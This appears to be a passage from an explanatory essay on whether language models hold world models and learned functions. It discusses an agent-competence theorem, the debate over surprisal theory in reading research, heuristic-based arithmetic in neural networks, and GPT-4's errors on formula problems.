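For *P* = 0.5, a perfect agent with goals of up to 51 steps gives an error of at most 0.1. An agent that succeeds half as often as possible has the same error bound with goals of up to 101 steps. But if *P* is 0.001, the bound for the perfect agent with 51 steps is about 0.006, six times the probability. An agent can therefore meet the standard while knowing very little about unlikely outcomes, which are often the ones that matter for safety.

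The theorem is uninformative when *n* = 1. Richens and colleagues prove separately that nobody can recover the probabilities from an agent that is perfect only at immediate goals, because such an agent needs to know only which action is best, not how likely that action is to work.

The theorem shows that the agent's choices "contain" the probabilities only in the sense that a suitable procedure can extract them. It doesn't show that any part of the network represents them. The procedure does some of the computation itself, much as the translation did when it made a cash register seem to keep a running total.

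Competence is a demanding assumption too. *World Models in Pieces* (2026) proves that, for an agent that falls short of it, one can construct a false world model that would make the agent's performance look competent. An observer then can't tell whether the agent knows the world and acts badly or acts well on wrong beliefs. The problem may be less severe in practice, since Richens and colleagues also recovered accurate models from agents that badly violated their assumption. But a low next-word penalty doesn't establish competence at goals that take many steps, and the world people live in isn't fully observed or unchanging. Richens and colleagues' theorem is therefore a reason to look for a world model in a language model, but it doesn't guarantee finding one.

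### Is "predicts the next word" a specification?

Psychologists also use next-word prediction to explain how much effort reading takes. A word's *surprisal* is the negative log of its probability in context, which is also the penalty used to train language models. *Surprisal theory* holds that words with higher surprisal take readers more effort. Many researchers now get the probabilities from language models. They regard the theory as a computational-level account, one on which it doesn't matter how anyone calculates the probabilities.

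Buxó-Lugo, De Santo and colleagues disagree in *Surprisal is Not a Theory* (2026). They compared three models of similar size: GPT-2, Pythia-160M, and RoBERTa, which was trained to fill in missing words using the text on both sides. The final probabilities from GPT-2 and Pythia had a correlation of 0.92. But when they converted each layer's activations into guesses at the next word, the models differed greatly. Pythia's early guesses were mostly strings of punctuation, RoBERTa's changed from words to fragments and back, and GPT-2's were mostly words throughout.

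Those experiments don't refute a computational-level theory by themselves. They are an example of multiple realisation, which any such theory allows for, as Buxó-Lugo and colleagues accept. Their better argument is that a number from an opaque model doesn't fully specify the theory. It leaves open whether readers predict words, fragments or letters, and why an improbable one should take more effort to read. The original versions of surprisal theory did address these questions, with explicit assumptions about grammar and how readers divide their effort.

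In a popular collection of reading times, the published data were mistakenly shifted by one word relative to the text, yet surprisal still predicted them successfully. A theory about the effort of reading a particular word should predict poorly when the data belong to the word next to it.

The same gap affects claims about language models. The description "it predicts the next word" is about equally true of GPT-2, Pythia, and a much better model. It leaves out what a model has to work out to predict well, which depends on the text. For example, knowing where the pieces are helps a model predict the next move in a record of a chess game.

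### When the function is a collection of heuristics

A language model that can add is better able to predict the number after "47 + 36 =". *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) examined how language models add. It found that a small share of the neurons each responded to a simple pattern, such as one of the numbers falling within a certain range, and raised the scores of the answers associated with that pattern. Together, these heuristics accounted for most of the models' accuracy. The paper found no single procedure for addition, such as the method children learn at school.

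Here is a made-up case in the same spirit. For 47 + 36, one group of neurons favours answers from 80 to 89 and another favours answers that end in 3. Neither adds, but only 83 gets support from both. If the first group is off by ten, the model will answer 73 or 93, with the right last digit. (Gemini's counts that were exactly 100 short have this form, though the cause may be different.)

A model that adds using a list of tricks can still have a function beyond those tricks, because a specification doesn't require a neat algorithm. Someone who has memorised the times tables up to 12 can multiply small numbers, and if they answer 54 for 7 × 8, they have made a mistake in multiplication. If the model's heuristics leave only the right answer for every pair of numbers up to 999, then the model adds numbers up to 999. It does so because most sums in its training text are correct, so adding lowers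 the training penalty. Griffiths and colleagues likewise treat logic and grammar as descriptions of the problem.

It is harder to say which inputs the specification applies to. GPT-4 correctly multiplied 328 by 9/5 and added 32, the formula for converting Celsius to Fahrenheit. Asked to multiply 328 by 7/5 and add 31, it answered 457.6 instead of 490.2. Both answers are consistent with "it converts temperatures", but the second is inconsistent with "it applies the formula it is given". The narrower description is still a good specification. McCoy's group found it by asking what is common in internet text and then choosing inputs for which the two descriptions imply different answers.

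Some collections of heuristics will be hard to describe this way. If the heuristics fail in scattered places that no one would expect from the task or the training data, the only accurate description is a list of what the model does. The model still has a learned function, as any network does, but a researcher who says that it does addition is describing the problem its developers hoped it would solve.
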